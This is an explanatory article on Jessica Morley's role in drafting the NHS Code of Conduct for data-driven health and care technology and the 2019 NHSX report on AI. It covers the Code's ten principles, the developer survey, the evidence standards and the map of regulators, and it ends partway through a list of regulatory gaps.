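# Jessica Morley's work on the NHS code of conduct for health technology and the 2019 NHSX report on AI

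## What was Jessica Morley's role in NHS policy on AI?

Jessica Morley is a researcher in digital ethics who advised the UK government on health technology from 2017 to early 2020. In those years she worked on two documents about how companies should develop AI for the National Health Service (NHS). One is the Code of Conduct for data-driven health and care technology, which the Department of Health and Social Care issued in September 2018 and revised in February 2019. It covers software that collects, uses or analyses health data, including AI. The other is *Artificial Intelligence: How to get it right* (2019), which Morley edited with Indra Joshi for NHSX, a government unit for digital health. Joshi was NHSX's director of AI by February 2020, according to *Regulating AI in health and care* (2020).

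Ministers, officials, think tanks and academics also worked on both documents, and accounts of who wrote the Code conflict.

### The department, the NHS and NHSX

DHSC is the ministry responsible for health policy in England, and its ministers answer to Parliament. NHS England is a separate public body, which in 2018 distributed most of the health budget and oversaw the services it paid for. A third body, NHS Improvement, supervised hospitals' finances and standards, and all three had a say in technology.

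In 2019 the government brought teams from the three together in NHSX. Joshi and Morley wrote that its purpose was to "drive digital transformation and lead policy, implementation and change", in line with the Health Secretary's plans for technology. According to Fenech and Buston (2020) in *AI in Cardiac Imaging*, one of its first acts was to take charge of enforcing a ban on exclusive data-sharing agreements between hospitals and companies.

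Lewis (2019), in *Health tech*, expected NHSX to launch in April 2019 and be fully operational in October, while Fenech and Buston put the launch in July. Perhaps staff began work in the spring, before a formal start in the summer.

### Why the NHS wanted rules in 2018

By 2018 hospitals were already using AI. *New guidance to help NHS patients benefit from digital technology* (2018), a government notice of 5 September, gave the examples of diagnosing heart disease and lung cancer and matching patients to clinical trials. Such tools need patient data, which the NHS and central government have "strong duties to steward responsibly", according to a passage that CILIP (2018), the UK's library and information association, quoted when it covered the first Code.

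Some lawyers saw the Code as a response to data deals that had gone wrong. In *UK Government publishes draft Code of Conduct* (2018), Simmons & Simmons mentioned "unfortunate headlines" about data sharing in the preceding months. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, cited the 2015 agreement between the Royal Free Hospital and DeepMind, Google's AI company. According to the firm, the parties used a template NHS contract that did not suit the arrangement, and Google received large amounts of patient data that fell outside the programme's remit. Taylor Wessing thought the Code's principles would help prevent a repeat. The government's notice did not mention the case.

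The government's stated aims were partly commercial. It wanted to get taxpayers a good deal from technology companies, get useful products to patients faster, and provide clear guidelines on protecting patient data.

The law already covered much of this. Anyone handling identifiable patient data had to comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's Data Protection Act 2018. Fenech and Buston point out that consent is only one of several legal grounds for using data under the GDPR, so a company could sometimes use records lawfully without asking each patient. The common law duty of confidentiality also applied. According to the 2019 report, a developer who built software from medical records was also doing research and needed approval from the Health Research Authority, even if doctors would later use the product to treat patients. Software that counted as a medical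 device needed CE marking, the European certification that a product meets the legal requirements for sale. A 2018 Act gave the National Data Guardian, an independent champion for patients on data matters, the power to issue official guidance that NHS bodies and their contractors had to take into account.

These rules did not settle how a company should explain an algorithm to the people it affects, how much proof of benefit a digital product needs, or what the NHS should get in return for its data. Joshi and Morley later wrote that most of the Code's ten principles restated existing law or NHS guidance, and that only the three on these subjects were entirely new. The Code was voluntary and supplemented the Data Ethics Framework for the public sector, which a different ministry had published six days earlier, as LexBlog noted.

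### Morley's posts, 2017 to 2020

According to her portfolio page, Bold.pro's *Jessica Rose Morley*, Morley worked as a data analyst for an NHS commissioning group in Richmond from 2012 to 2014, then spent three years in commercial research. She joined DHSC as a technology adviser in July 2017, moved to NHSX as its AI subject matter expert in April 2019, and left in January 2020.

The months in that account come only from the Bold.pro page, large parts of which are unfilled template text, so they are best treated as approximate. The jobs themselves are better documented. NHS England's page *Posts by Jess Morley* described her as a tech adviser to DHSC on policy for data-driven technology, and the Bennett Institute, an Oxford centre for health data research where she later worked, confirms the NHSX job. Morley's first-person biography on BMJ Future Health, *Jessica Morley*, is also consistent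 with a move in 2019, as she called herself the lead adviser on data-driven technology at DHSC, "soon to be NHSX".

Morley was also a student for most of this period. The Oxford Internet Institute's page *Jess Morley* dates her master's course from October 2018 to August 2020 and her doctorate from October 2020 to December 2023. She studied the ethics of using health information with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who later supervised her doctorate, and she was a research assistant in the Digital Ethics Lab. The first version of the Code came out a month before her master's course began, and she worked on the revised Code and the 2019 report while studying the same questions at Oxford.

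The two roles can be hard to separate in her publications. *NHS AI Lab*, by Morley and Floridi, discusses a £250 million programme that the Health Secretary, Matt Hancock, announced in August 2019. According to the dates on Bold.pro, Morley was working at NHSX when he announced it, but the paper's title page gives only her Oxford affiliation. By the same dates, she started at the Bennett Institute in October 2019, three months before she left NHSX.

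### Who wrote the Code

Morley wrote in her BMJ Future Health biography that she had spent much of the previous two years "leading the development and co-authoring" of the Code, but Taylor Wessing described the first version as "authored by Health Minister Lord O'Shaughnessy".

The official notice of September 2018 does not support Taylor Wessing's claim that O'Shaughnessy wrote the Code. According to the notice, he announced the Code at an NHS conference and said "we have today launched" it, but the notice does not identify who drafted the text. The 2019 survey *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* lists DHSC as the issuer and names no individual author. Ministers routinely launch documents that their officials have written, so Taylor Wessing may have mistaken the minister who presented the Code for its author.

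The evidence of Morley's part in the revised version is better. The day after DHSC released it, a government blog published *Ethics is our competitive advantage* (2019), which ends with the Twitter handles of Joshi and Morley. They called the revision "our updated Code of Conduct" and justified it by arguing that developers who behave ethically have a commercial advantage, and that the whole economy would share in it if enough of them worked in the UK. They also admitted that two of the principles, on algorithms and on commercial strategy, still needed much clearer guidance. Eight months later, they signed the account of the Code in the 2019 report.

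Neither of them wrote the revised Code alone. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the government and NHS England drew it up after consulting industry, academics, regulators and patient groups. Fenech and Buston add that its developers used a Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers questions over several rounds, seeing the group's pooled answers between rounds. Some of the ethical content came from outside government. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics pointed out in *Government 'Code of Conduct for data-driven health and care technology'* (2019) that the revised Code cited principles from the Council's 2015 report on biological and health data.

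Most plausibly, Morley led the work as an adviser and wrote the text with Joshi and perhaps other officials, while O'Shaughnessy launched the first version as the responsible minister. Morley herself says that she led it, and nothing in the official documents contradicts her. There is less evidence that she worked on the September 2018 draft than on the revision, because only her biography connects her with the draft, and in it she did not distinguish between the two versions.

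### Who wrote the 2019 report

Attribution is much easier here, because Joshi and Morley credited the writers part by part.

| Part of the 2019 report | Credited writers | Morley credited? |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Joshi, Morley | Yes |
| Survey of developers and scan of the market | Morley, Marie-Anne Demestihas, Sile Hertz, Ian Newington, Mike Trenell | Yes |
| Why AI needs ethics as well as regulation | Morley, Caio Machado, Christopher Burr, Josh Cowls, Mariarosaria Taddeo, Floridi | Yes |
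| Account of the Code | Joshi, Morley | Yes |
| Principle 7, on explaining algorithms | Olly Buston, Matthew Fenech, Nike Strukelj, Areeq Chowdhury, Morley, Joshi | Yes |
| Principle 8, on evidence standards | Mark Salmon, Bernice Dillon, Joshi, Felix Greaves, Neelam Patel | No |
| Principle 10, on commercial strategy | Office for Life Sciences | No |
| Online self-assurance portal for developers | Morley, Hertz, Demestihas, Joseph Connor, Hugh Hathaway, Francesco Stefani | Yes |
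| Map of regulators | Eleonora Harwich, Claudia Martinez | No |
| Data access and protection | Dawn Monaghan, Juliet Tizzard and others | No |
| Barriers to adoption | Asheem Singh, Charlotte Holloway | No |
| Measuring impact | Sarah Deeny, Hannah Knight and others | No |
| Workforce | Chris Holmes, Adrian Smith and others | No |
| International guidance | Clara Lubbers, Meredith Makeham, Rodney Ecclestone, Joshi | No |

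Morley is listed first on the survey chapter, the ethics section and the portal. If the order reflects each person's share of the work, as it often does in academic writing, those parts are most clearly hers. In her biography, she also took credit for designing a "State of the Data-Driven HealthTech Ecosystem survey", probably an earlier name for the State of the Nation survey that the chapter reports. She wrote the ethics section with Floridi and others, so her studies contributed directly to a government document.

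Her share of the guidance on Principle 7 looks smaller. Buston and Fenech, who are listed first in its credits, worked for Future Advocacy, a think tank on emerging technology. They later described the resources it recommends as their organisation's contribution to the report. The Office for Life Sciences, a different part of government, supplied the text on commercial strategy. Other people therefore provided much of the detail on the two principles that Joshi and Morley had called unclear in February.

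As editors, Joshi and Morley presumably shaped the chapters that others wrote, but the credits don't show how much. The difference between editing and writing matters when quoting the report. For instance, Harwich and Martinez wrote that no regulator directly oversees the quality of the data used to train algorithms.

### Timeline, September 2018 to January 2020

- **5 September 2018:** O'Shaughnessy announces the first version of the Code, as a draft for consultation.
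- **Autumn 2018:** DHSC, NHS England and the AHSN Network, a group of regional bodies that spread new ideas in the NHS, publish a report on AI in health and care. It highlights the need for a code of conduct, according to the Innovation Agency (2019), an NHS body in north-west England.
- **October 2018:** Morley begins her master's course at the Oxford Internet Institute.
- **19 February 2019:** DHSC releases the revised Code, as Digital Health reported in *Ten principles of NHS AI code of conduct published* (2019). Joshi and Morley's blog post follows the next day.
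- **April 2019:** Morley moves from DHSC to NHSX.
- **May to June 2019:** The second State of the Nation survey runs for four weeks.
- **July 2019:** NHSX launches, on Fenech and Buston's dating. The journal Eurohealth (2019) publishes an article by Morley and Joshi on policy for AI in health and care.
- **8 August 2019:** Hancock announces the NHS AI Lab, a national programme to speed up the safe use of AI in health and care.
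- **30 October 2019:** NHSX publishes the 2019 report and announces it in a blog post, *The NHS Artificial Intelligence Lab* (2019). The web edition now on the NHS site bears a later date, 28 January 2022.
- **January 2020:** Morley leaves NHSX.

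## What did the Code of Conduct ask of technology suppliers?

The Code set out ten principles for suppliers of data-driven technology and five commitments from the government in return. O'Shaughnessy called the principles "the rules of engagement between industry and the health and care system". Signing up was voluntary. According to UKAuthority's *Government publishes guidance for data in healthcare tech*, DHSC said that the Code did not replace or change any existing regulatory requirement. Ignoring the Code was therefore not itself illegal, but companies still had to obey the laws it restated.

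### The ten principles and the five commitments

Joshi and Morley named Principles 7, 8 and 10 as new but did not match each of the other seven to a particular rule. The last column of the table does this where possible. It draws mainly on *Unleashing the potential of data-driven health and care* (Hale and Drabu, 2018), in which two lawyers went through the first version of the code.

| Principle, February 2019 | Number in September 2018 | New, or already in law or guidance? |
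|---|---|---|
| 1. Understand users, their needs and the context | 1 | Existing, probably NHS design guidance |
| 2. Define the outcome and how the technology will contribute to it | 2 | Existing, according to Joshi and Morley |
| 3. Use data in line with the guidelines for its purpose | 4 | Existing data protection law |
| 4. Be fair, transparent and accountable about data | 3 | Existing data protection law |
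| 5. Use open standards | 5 | Existing NHS standards |
| 6. Be transparent about the limits of the data and algorithms | 6 | Existing guidance on data quality |
| 7. Show the type of algorithm, the ethical examination of data use, and the plans for validation and integration into care | 10 | New |
| 8. Generate evidence of effectiveness and value for money | 9 | New |
| 9. Make security integral to the design | 7 | Existing data protection law and NHS security rules |
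| 10. Define the commercial strategy | 8 | New |

For its part, DHSC promised to simplify regulation and funding, make room for experiments, encourage the NHS to adopt new products, make it easier for NHS systems to exchange data, and listen to users. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital innovation in the NHS* (2018), DHSC meant the changes to regulation and funding to correct an imbalance in which research got far more support than the rollout of finished products, and it planned a "Kitemark", a quality label for digital health products, to encourage adoption.

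Lawyers and journalists had doubts about these promises. Simmons & Simmons noticed that DHSC was offering to simplify regulation while adding a new approval scheme, and could not tell whether the Kitemark would apply to products already regulated as medical devices. In *Breaking down the UK's code of conduct for data-driven healthcare technology*, Postelnicu asked whether the government could make NHS systems work together when much of the service still ran on paper.

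### What changed between September 2018 and February 2019

DHSC issued the first version as a working document, with a questionnaire inviting comments on every principle and commitment. Officials also consulted people face to face in the last three months of 2018. They had planned to publish the final version in December, but it came out in February.

DHSC presented the updated code as new. SCL's *Updated Code of Conduct for use of AI in NHS systems published* (2019) disputed this, saying DHSC had mainly shortened and reordered the principles and replaced references to the GDPR with ones to the Data Protection Act 2018.

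SCL was largely right, but some of the rewording changed what suppliers had to do. In September's principle on algorithms, DHSC asked them to show the evidence for choosing an algorithm and their plans for monitoring it over time. In February, it dropped both and asked instead for an ethical examination of data use and a plan for fitting the product into care. It also added value for money to the principle on evidence, and replaced the principle on using only as much data as the user's need justified with a vaguer one about following "appropriate guidelines".

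According to Pinsent Masons' *Code on data-driven health technologies developed in the UK*, the first version of the code told suppliers that transparency would help them meet a "right to explanation" under Article 12 of the GDPR. Lawyers disagree about whether the GDPR creates such a right. The corresponding sentence in the revision, which Pinsent Masons also quoted, mentions only people's rights under the 2018 Act. The phrase "right to explanation" reappeared in NHSX's guidance on Principle 7, published in October 2019.

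February's text was probably not the last, as Fenech and Buston described the Code as already in its third iteration in their 2020 article.

### Principle 7: explaining the algorithm

Principle 7 was meant to deal with the "black box" problem, where a machine learning system gives useful answers but nobody can follow how it reaches them. Under the revised Code, a supplier had to write a clear specification of what its algorithm did, its known strengths and limitations, how it learned, and whether it was ready for use or still in training. It also had to cover the likely demands on resources and explain how the use had been judged acceptable.

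Fenech and Buston, who helped write the later guidance, thought that developers needed more than the Code's aims. Most developers came from technology, were unfamiliar with the norms of health care, and wanted to know how to meet those aims.

The 2019 report set out one general process and five specific ones. The general process is a stakeholder analysis, in which the developer identifies everyone the product affects, directly or indirectly, and studies the setting in which people will use it. The developer then works through two grids, a value matrix and a consequence matrix, to consider what each group wants and worries about. NHSX wanted developers to repeat this regularly.

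The five specific processes are:

1. **Describe the data and the algorithm.** The developer reports how it obtained the data and trained the algorithm. It can use a datasheet, a standard record of where a dataset came from and what it contains, or the Open Data Institute's Data Ethics Canvas, a set of questions about data use. For a machine learning model it can add a model card, a short document on the model's intended uses and measured performance.
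2. **Prove that it works.** The developer submits the product to external validation, which means testing on standard datasets that it did not use to build the product. Early in development, it also agrees with NHSX how to audit the product continuously, including which inputs and outputs to check. It reports its studies in a standard format, such as those from the EQUATOR Network, which works on guidelines for reporting health research.
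3. **Show how it fits into the health system.** The developer identifies the care pathway that the tool will change and any others that it might affect. A tool for diabetes, for instance, could change the work of heart and kidney clinics, because they see many of the same patients.
4. **Explain it to those who use it and those it affects.** The developer makes clear how much of a decision is automatic and how much a person contributes. It uses the stakeholder analysis to find out what counts as a meaningful explanation for each group, and works with patient organisations on the language. If the explanation remains too complex for lay people, it supports a body that patients trust, such as a charity for their disease, to act for them.
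5. **Justify the use.** The developer consults people about whether the use is acceptable, through user research or a citizens' jury, for example. The guidance suggests that nurses should help develop any algorithm that sets their rotas. The developer records its reasons and keeps checking how users react.

Finally, the developer publishes the results openly.

The second process was the hardest to carry out in 2019. The guidance called for standard validation datasets "as and when these become available", but Harwich and Martinez wrote elsewhere in the report that no standards yet existed for validating algorithms. The guidance also called for continuous audit, which restored the monitoring that DHSC had dropped from the principle's wording in February.

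The fourth process does not specify how much explanation is enough. In their article, Fenech and Buston distinguish explaining fully how a model works from explaining only the parts that matter to a particular person. They favour the second, with deeper explanations where the risk is higher or the patients are more vulnerable. They say patients must always know when an algorithm is making or supporting a decision.

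### Principle 8: evidence that it works

Before 2019, NHS organisations had no common test of whether a digital product was worth buying. NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies user guide* attributes inconsistent purchasing decisions across the UK to difficulties like this. To support Principle 8, NICE worked on an evidence standards framework, published in March 2019, with NHSX, Public Health England and MedCity, an organisation for life science companies in south-east England.

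The framework sorts products by what they do and how much harm they could cause. A tool that makes diagnoses needs much more evidence than an app that only communicates information. Diagnostic tools belong to tier 3b, along with products that treat patients or guide their care through active monitoring or calculation. Suppliers have to provide evidence of clinical effectiveness and economic impact. Medicine traditionally relies on randomised controlled trials for such evidence, but according to the 2019 report, these were not always practical for digital products.

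In 2019 the framework covered only AI with fixed algorithms. The report said that separate standards, including Principle 7, would apply to adaptive algorithms, which keep changing after they are put into use. This left a gap, because Principle 7 told developers how to describe and audit an algorithm but did not set a level of proof for each kind of product. According to Harwich and Martinez, regulators had not settled the matter either.

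### Principle 10: sharing the value of NHS data

Hospitals have not always known what to ask for in return for patient data. Hale and Drabu read the commercial principle in the code's first version as advice mainly for NHS buyers, who should decide what they wanted before they talked to a company. That included how long the deal would last, what value each side added and who would own the intellectual property. According to Osborne Clarke, the commercial strategy should ensure that the NHS's contribution was "fully recognised and compensated".

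The Code left the form of payment open. LexBlog listed the options as royalties, lower prices, shares in the company and improved datasets. Some companies had already made such deals. Sensyne Health gave three NHS trusts shares and a portion of its royalties. Postelnicu reported that DeepMind offered Moorfields Eye Hospital five years' free use of an eye-scan system across 30 sites if clinical trials validated it.

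The Office for Life Sciences later wrote five guiding principles for data deals, which the government published in July 2019. The first says that any use of non-public NHS data must have the explicit aim of improving patients' care or the running of the NHS. The 2019 report promised a National Centre of Expertise in NHSX to help hospitals negotiate, draft standard contracts and set benchmarks for a good agreement. It left the meaning of a "fair" share to public consultation, which NHS England and the independent initiative Understanding Patient Data were then running.

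In later guidance, NHS England advised organisations to focus on supplying data that researchers need, "rather than seeking value shares that stifle innovation".

### The self-assurance portal

NHSX was developing an online self-assurance portal with University College London to help suppliers follow all ten principles. The portal was a workbook version of the Code. For each new product, developers would answer questions on every principle and give specific evidence. One question under Principle 3 asked whether they used data only for the purpose they had gathered it for. Developers would then see charts comparing their answers with those of other developers.

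NHSX was piloting the workbook with public and private organisations by mid-2019 and was still developing the portal in October. It is unclear whether the portal ever opened. NHSX replaced the Code with a new guide in January 2021, so the questions would have needed rewriting by then.

### An illustration: a tool that reads mammograms

Suppose a company wants to sell the NHS a tool that looks for signs of cancer in mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening. Some details of this example come from *NHS Code of conduct for data-driven health and care technology*, in which Kheiron, a maker of such software, answered the ten principles in the code's first version. In England, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, but a shortage of radiologists makes this hard to sustain. The tool would replace one of the two readers, and any disagreement with the other would go to the usual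 arbitration.

**Principle 7.** The stakeholder analysis would cover at least the women invited for screening, the radiologists and the clinics that treat cancer. The company would then go through the five processes:

- *Data and algorithm:* The datasheet would disclose any gaps in the data. Kheiron's first study, for example, used images from one manufacturer's machines at European screening centres. The model card would rule out unsuitable uses, such as reading men's mammograms.
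- *Proof:* An outside body would test the tool on NHS images from other machines and from women of different ethnic backgrounds. *Adoption of artificial intelligence in breast imaging* gives a reason for this, which is that systems trained on data that underrepresents some groups may not work as well for them. After installation, the company and NHSX would keep checking how many cancers the tool missed and how many healthy women it recalled.
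- *Health system:* If the tool sped up diagnosis but treatment clinics had no extra capacity, patients would face a longer and more anxious wait. The company would have to report that risk.
- *Explanation:* A radiologist might need to see which part of the image had raised suspicion. A patient might want to know that software had read her scan and that a radiologist had also looked at it. A breast cancer charity could help with the wording.
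- *Justification:* The company could ask a citizens' jury whether software should replace a second reader at all, and record the answer.

**Principle 8.** The tool helps make diagnoses, so it would fall into tier 3b. The company would need to show that a radiologist working with the tool did at least as well as two radiologists, and at what cost. The framework could still apply if the company improved the tool by releasing tested new versions, but it would not if the tool kept retraining itself on each hospital's scans.

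Hospitals would supply the images, and their radiologists' past readings would help train the tool. Under Principle 10, the hospitals would need to decide before signing whether they wanted a discount, a royalty or shares, and who would own the improved algorithm. Kheiron's answer on this principle gave little detail. The company expected its software to save the NHS money and said that grants covered its clinical partners' costs, but it left its business model for later. The Code was voluntary, so Kheiron didn't have to say more.

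### Ethics as a competitive advantage

Joshi and Morley also used mammograms in *Ethics is our competitive advantage*, their blog post on the revised Code. They imagined that in 2029 an algorithm would compare a patient's scan with millions of others in seconds, whereas women in 2019 often waited two weeks for a result. They warned that the NHS could "go very wrong" on the way there if it neglected problems such as bias and liability, but they also knew that too much regulation could keep good products out. To avoid both risks, they proposed setting clear boundaries and letting companies innovate freely within them.

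Joshi and Morley's claim that ethical companies would gain an advantage suited the government's commercial aims. According to Clinical Services Journal's *New code of conduct announced for NHS AI systems*, these included making the UK the best place in the world to invest in health technology. They did not explain where the advantage would come from, but one possible source is public trust. In a KPMG survey of 2,000 UK adults, reported by Pinsent Masons in 2018, 56% said they would share their data with the NHS if it improved the service, but only 15% would share it with drug companies. A company that earned more trust might get better access to data.

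The other likely source is the NHS's power as a buyer. Companies that followed the Code would win the contracts if hospitals refused products that fell short of it. Without those checks, these companies would pay for stakeholder analysis and outside testing while their rivals saved the money, so the argument is much stronger if someone enforces the Code.

Joshi and Morley also argued that responsibility for safe technology should be shared by technology companies, policymakers, regulators, buyers, care providers, researchers, carers and insurers. This makes sense, since a developer cannot stop a hospital from using its product on the wrong patients. But sharing responsibility can leave some tasks without anyone in charge of them. In the 2019 report, Harwich and Martinez found that no single body was responsible for the whole regulatory process.

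### Objections to the Code

Reactions to the Code were mostly favourable. Alan Davies of the Innovation Agency called it essential for building public trust, and Fenech and Buston described it as "broadly well-received", though they had worked on the guidance.

Lawyers saw enforcement as the Code's main weakness. Hale and Drabu thought it would be critical to the Code's success and suggested that the NHS might write the principles into its standard contracts. Taylor Wessing's *New government code of conduct for data-driven technologies* (2018) gave companies a reason to take part anyway, as those that engaged early could help shape later policy. The government had said from the start that it would seek to enforce the standards in future. The Code still had no legal force of its own in February 2019, but by then Simon Eccles, the chief clinical information officer for health and care, was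 saying that it "sets the bar companies will need to meet", according to Digital Health.

In mid-2019, Joshi and Morley wrote that a voluntary code would not protect sufficiently against higher-risk systems, which would need firmer rules. The 2019 report also proposed using funding to encourage compliance, after almost a third of the developers surveyed said that they were not following the Code or were unsure. All funding applications would state that NHSX expected developers to comply.

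Carol Dezateux, who chaired the steering group for a project on data-driven technology at the Academy of Medical Sciences, raised a different objection. In the Academy's *Response to code of conduct for data driven health and care technology*, she noted that the first principle was about understanding users' needs. A company can do that without giving patients any say in what it builds. Dezateux also wanted patients and the public to be "active and meaningful partners" in developing the technology.

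Joshi and Morley seem to have agreed, at least partly. In their blog post, they called for working with patients and paying attention to people who cannot or do not want to use the NHS digitally. The guidance on Principle 7 went further by recommending patient groups and citizens' juries, but it let developers choose whom to consult and what to do with the answers.

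## What did the 2019 NHSX report find and propose?

The 2019 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, described a young industry. Developers were concentrating on diagnosis, and only about a third expected their products to be ready for large-scale use within a year. Many did not know which rules applied to them. The report's contributors blamed much of the confusion on poor coordination between regulators, and argued that the NHS needed ethical guidance as well as law. Most of their proposals built on work already under way.

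### What AI products existed in 2019

NHSX used a horizon scan by the Innovation Observatory of the National Institute for Health Research (NIHR) to find out what was on the market. The Observatory searched academic publications, clinical trial databases and records of market authorisation from around the world. It found 132 AI products for diagnosis or screening, covering 70 conditions. Ninety of the products addressed priorities in the NHS Long Term Plan, and 45 of those 90 had European market authorisation.

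A graphic in the same chapter has different totals: 137 unique products, 90 that met the plan's priorities and 40 with authorisation. The 137 may include five products that were not for diagnosis or screening, but nothing similar explains the gap between 45 and 40.

In one of the headline findings, Morley and her co-writers stated that "just under half" of the products available globally had market authorisation, which the health service magazine HSJ repeated as half. This matches the 40 authorised products out of 90 (44%), but the 90 are only the products that matched NHS priorities. If the scan found no other authorised products, the share of the whole market was between 29% and 34%. That is closer to the 21% with regulatory approval that the Observatory found in 2021, according to NHS England's *2020-21: A year in the life of the NHS AI Lab*, though the two scans may have counted differently.

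The areas with the most products were heart health (8), brain imaging and stroke (7), breast imaging (5), chest X-rays (3) and retinal imaging (2). These total only 25, so most of the products were spread across other conditions, with few for each.

Morley and her co-writers gave two reasons why AI suited diagnosis. Hospitals store most radiology images in a standard digital format, which gives developers good data for training and testing, whereas many health records are unstructured or still on paper. Image recognition was also more mature than other kinds of machine learning. But they noted that algorithms had detected tumours only "within constrained conditions".

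### Who answered the survey

The second source was the State of the Nation survey of developers. The first round, in early 2018, drew 131 responses, according to NHS Learning Hub's *Accelerating Artificial Intelligence in health and care*. Joshi and Morley (2019), in *Understanding what's "out there"*, announced the second round with the AHSN Network. They wanted to know what developers were building, where they got their data, whether they had checked for bias and which ethical or regulatory guidance they followed.

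The survey ran for four weeks in May and June 2019. The report's chapter on it does not give the number of respondents, but Morley and Joshi put it at 162 in a preview of the results, *NHSX: building solid foundations for the future* (2019). Two of the report's charts cover only 112 people. Perhaps the other 50 skipped those questions, or NHSX left them out because their products were at too early a stage. The share of products for diagnosis, 48.15%, matches 78 out of 162, so that figure uses the whole group. The report's percentages are therefore calculated from different totals, and readers cannot always tell which total applies.

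The survey probably makes developers look more careful than they were. Joshi and Morley invited people to take part through a government blog, and companies that read government blogs were probably more likely both to answer and to know the rules. Respondents were also describing their own conduct, and there is no sign that NHSX checked their answers. Joshi and Morley published no estimate of how many developers there were in total.

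Of the products, 67% were for clinicians and 59% were for secondary care, which mostly means hospitals. More than half (57%) relied on patient data, and 19% used data generated by an algorithm. Most respondents did not know what commercial arrangement gave them access to their data. Companies may have been careless about contracts, or the people who filled in the survey may not have been the ones who negotiated them.

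The chart in the PDF edition of *Artificial Intelligence* shows that 34 of 112 developers (30%) thought their product was quite or very likely to be ready for use at scale within a year. The number rose to 75 for three years and 100 for five. Press reports gave different figures. Digital Health's *Twenty developers ‘confident’ their AI will be ready for NHS* (2019) reported that 20 developers expected to be ready within a year and a further 70 within five, and HSJ used the same numbers. The preview also differs from the chart. In it, Morley and Joshi wrote that about a quarter of developers thought readiness fairly unlikely even in five years, whereas the chart shows only 8 of 112.

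The one-year figure is the best supported of these. When NHSX repeated the survey in 2021, 54% of developers expected to be ready within a year. NHS England described this as a rise of 24 percentage points, which implies 30% in 2019.

### What developers said about ethics and regulation

HSJ led its coverage with the finding that half of developers did not seek ethical approval before starting work. The survey question seems to have been broader. In their preview, Morley and Joshi wrote that 50% had sought "ethical approval or advice from a health regulator", so fewer than half may have sought ethical approval itself.

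However, the question was only about the start of development, so some of the rest may have applied later, and some products may not have needed approval. But since 57% relied on patient data, at least a few of the developers who had sought neither approval nor advice were probably using it.

Half of developers did not plan to seek CE marking. Of these, 53% said that the medical device rules did not apply to their product. Morley and her co-authors suspected a general misunderstanding, because it was often unclear whether an algorithm counted as a medical device. They expected new rules in 2020 and 2022 to add to the uncertainty. Some of the developers may have been right, though, since a tool that predicts missed appointments, for example, does not diagnose or treat anyone.

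Later data support the overall figure. In 2021, 18% of developers had CE marking, about the same as in 2019, and 45% were applying for it. NHS England called the 45% an increase of 15%. If that means percentage points, about 30% were applying in 2019, and roughly half were neither certified nor applying.

Almost one-third of respondents were not following the Code or were unsure, mainly because they had not heard of it. In July, Morley and Joshi had presented the same result more positively, writing that 70% were following the Code and that its standards were "beginning to be recognised". Both readings are reasonable, since the revised Code was about three months old. However, the figure is a poor measure of conduct, because a developer who had never heard of the Code could still have been following the existing rules it included.

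The survey also asked about specific ethical issues. The web edition gives the answers as percentages, but they add up to 111% or 112%. The PDF shows the same numbers without percentage signs, so they are almost certainly counts of developers. The table converts these counts to percentages.

| Question to developers | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have you assessed possible bias in your data? | 81 (72%) | 14 (13%) | 17 (15%) |
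| Have you considered whether the system is fair? | 84 (75%) | 13 (12%) | 15 (13%) |
| Have you built explainability into the design? | 83 (75%) | 9 (8%) | 19 (17%) |
| Are you setting up ways to make the reasons for its outputs understandable? | 96 (86%) | 5 (4%) | 11 (10%) |
| Will you seek separate data for testing? | 71 (63%) | 23 (21%) | 18 (16%) |
| Will you seek separate data for validation? | 76 (68%) | 21 (19%) | 15 (13%) |

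The correction makes developers look somewhat worse. For instance, the share who had assessed their data for bias falls from 81% to 72%. The answers about testing on separate data are the most worrying, because a system can look more accurate than it is when developers test it on its training data.

Morley and her co-authors said that the effect of unclear rules was "obvious" from these answers, since some companies were neglecting bias and explainability. But the survey can't show that unclear rules were the cause. Nobody compared developers who understood the rules with those who didn't, and the developers who answered "no" may have been short of money or at an early stage.

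### What the law allows and what developers should do

In the report's ethics section, Morley, Floridi and others argued that clearer rules would not be enough, because regulation covers only what people can and cannot do with AI. In health care, someone also has to decide whether a thing should be done. They called this soft ethics, a term from a 2018 article by Floridi, and it concerns choices that the law leaves open.

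One of the report's examples illustrates the difference. University College London Hospitals was trialling tools to predict which outpatients would miss their appointments. The hospital could use the predictions to send extra reminders, or it could book two patients into one slot when the first seems unlikely to come. Double-booking would save clinic time, but if both patients arrived, one would have to wait. Those kept waiting might often be people who had missed earlier appointments because they were ill or could not afford the journey. The law might well allow both uses, so the hospital would still have to choose between them.

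Morley and her co-writers also thought that considering ethics early would help the NHS prevent harm instead of reacting to it. They listed ten general concerns about health data, including privacy, consent, ownership and the exclusion of people who struggle with digital services. They then set out three groups of risks from algorithms, drawing on *The ethics of algorithms* (2016), a paper by Mittelstadt, Floridi and others:

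- An algorithm's evidence may be inconclusive, misguided or impossible to inspect. Doctors could then miss a disease or diagnose the wrong one, and the NHS could waste money and lose patients' trust. One of the sources cited here is a news article on fitness trackers that may measure heart rate less accurately in people of colour.
- Algorithms may produce unfair outcomes or change how care works. They could discriminate against some patients, weaken consent, or leave doctors with fewer skills because they practise less.
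- People may lose oversight of the system, so that it is unclear who is liable when it is unsafe or does not work.

The list is useful for spotting problems, but the writers did not rank the risks or estimate how likely they were.

In their account of the Code, Joshi and Morley argued that simply banning what everyone agrees should not be done would not be enough, because technology would always change faster than regulators could. That is a good argument for having some guidance beyond the law. It is weaker where the law itself has gaps, because soft ethics assumes that regulation has already ruled out the worst options. If nobody enforces a basic standard, a company has to rely on its own judgement, which may fail when good conduct is expensive. Gaps of this kind appear in the next part of the same report.

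### The map of regulators

Harwich and Martinez, of the think tank Reform, mapped the rules a developer had to follow, from the first idea to monitoring after sale. Reform made the map with NHSX and with help from regulators. Its report, *Data-driven Healthcare* (2019), explained that no single source listed everything a developer needed to know, so Reform also produced short animated videos and a presentation with links to official guidance.

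Harwich and Martinez reviewed the literature, held 40 interviews and ran three workshops with 31 participants in total. They counted five regulators:

- the Care Quality Commission, which inspects care providers
- the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law
- the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors
- the Health Research Authority
- the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which oversees medical devices

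Four other statutory bodies also had a role, including NICE and the National Data Guardian. Harwich and Martinez found five types of problem:

1. No single body was responsible for the whole process, which made it hard to coordinate the regulators.
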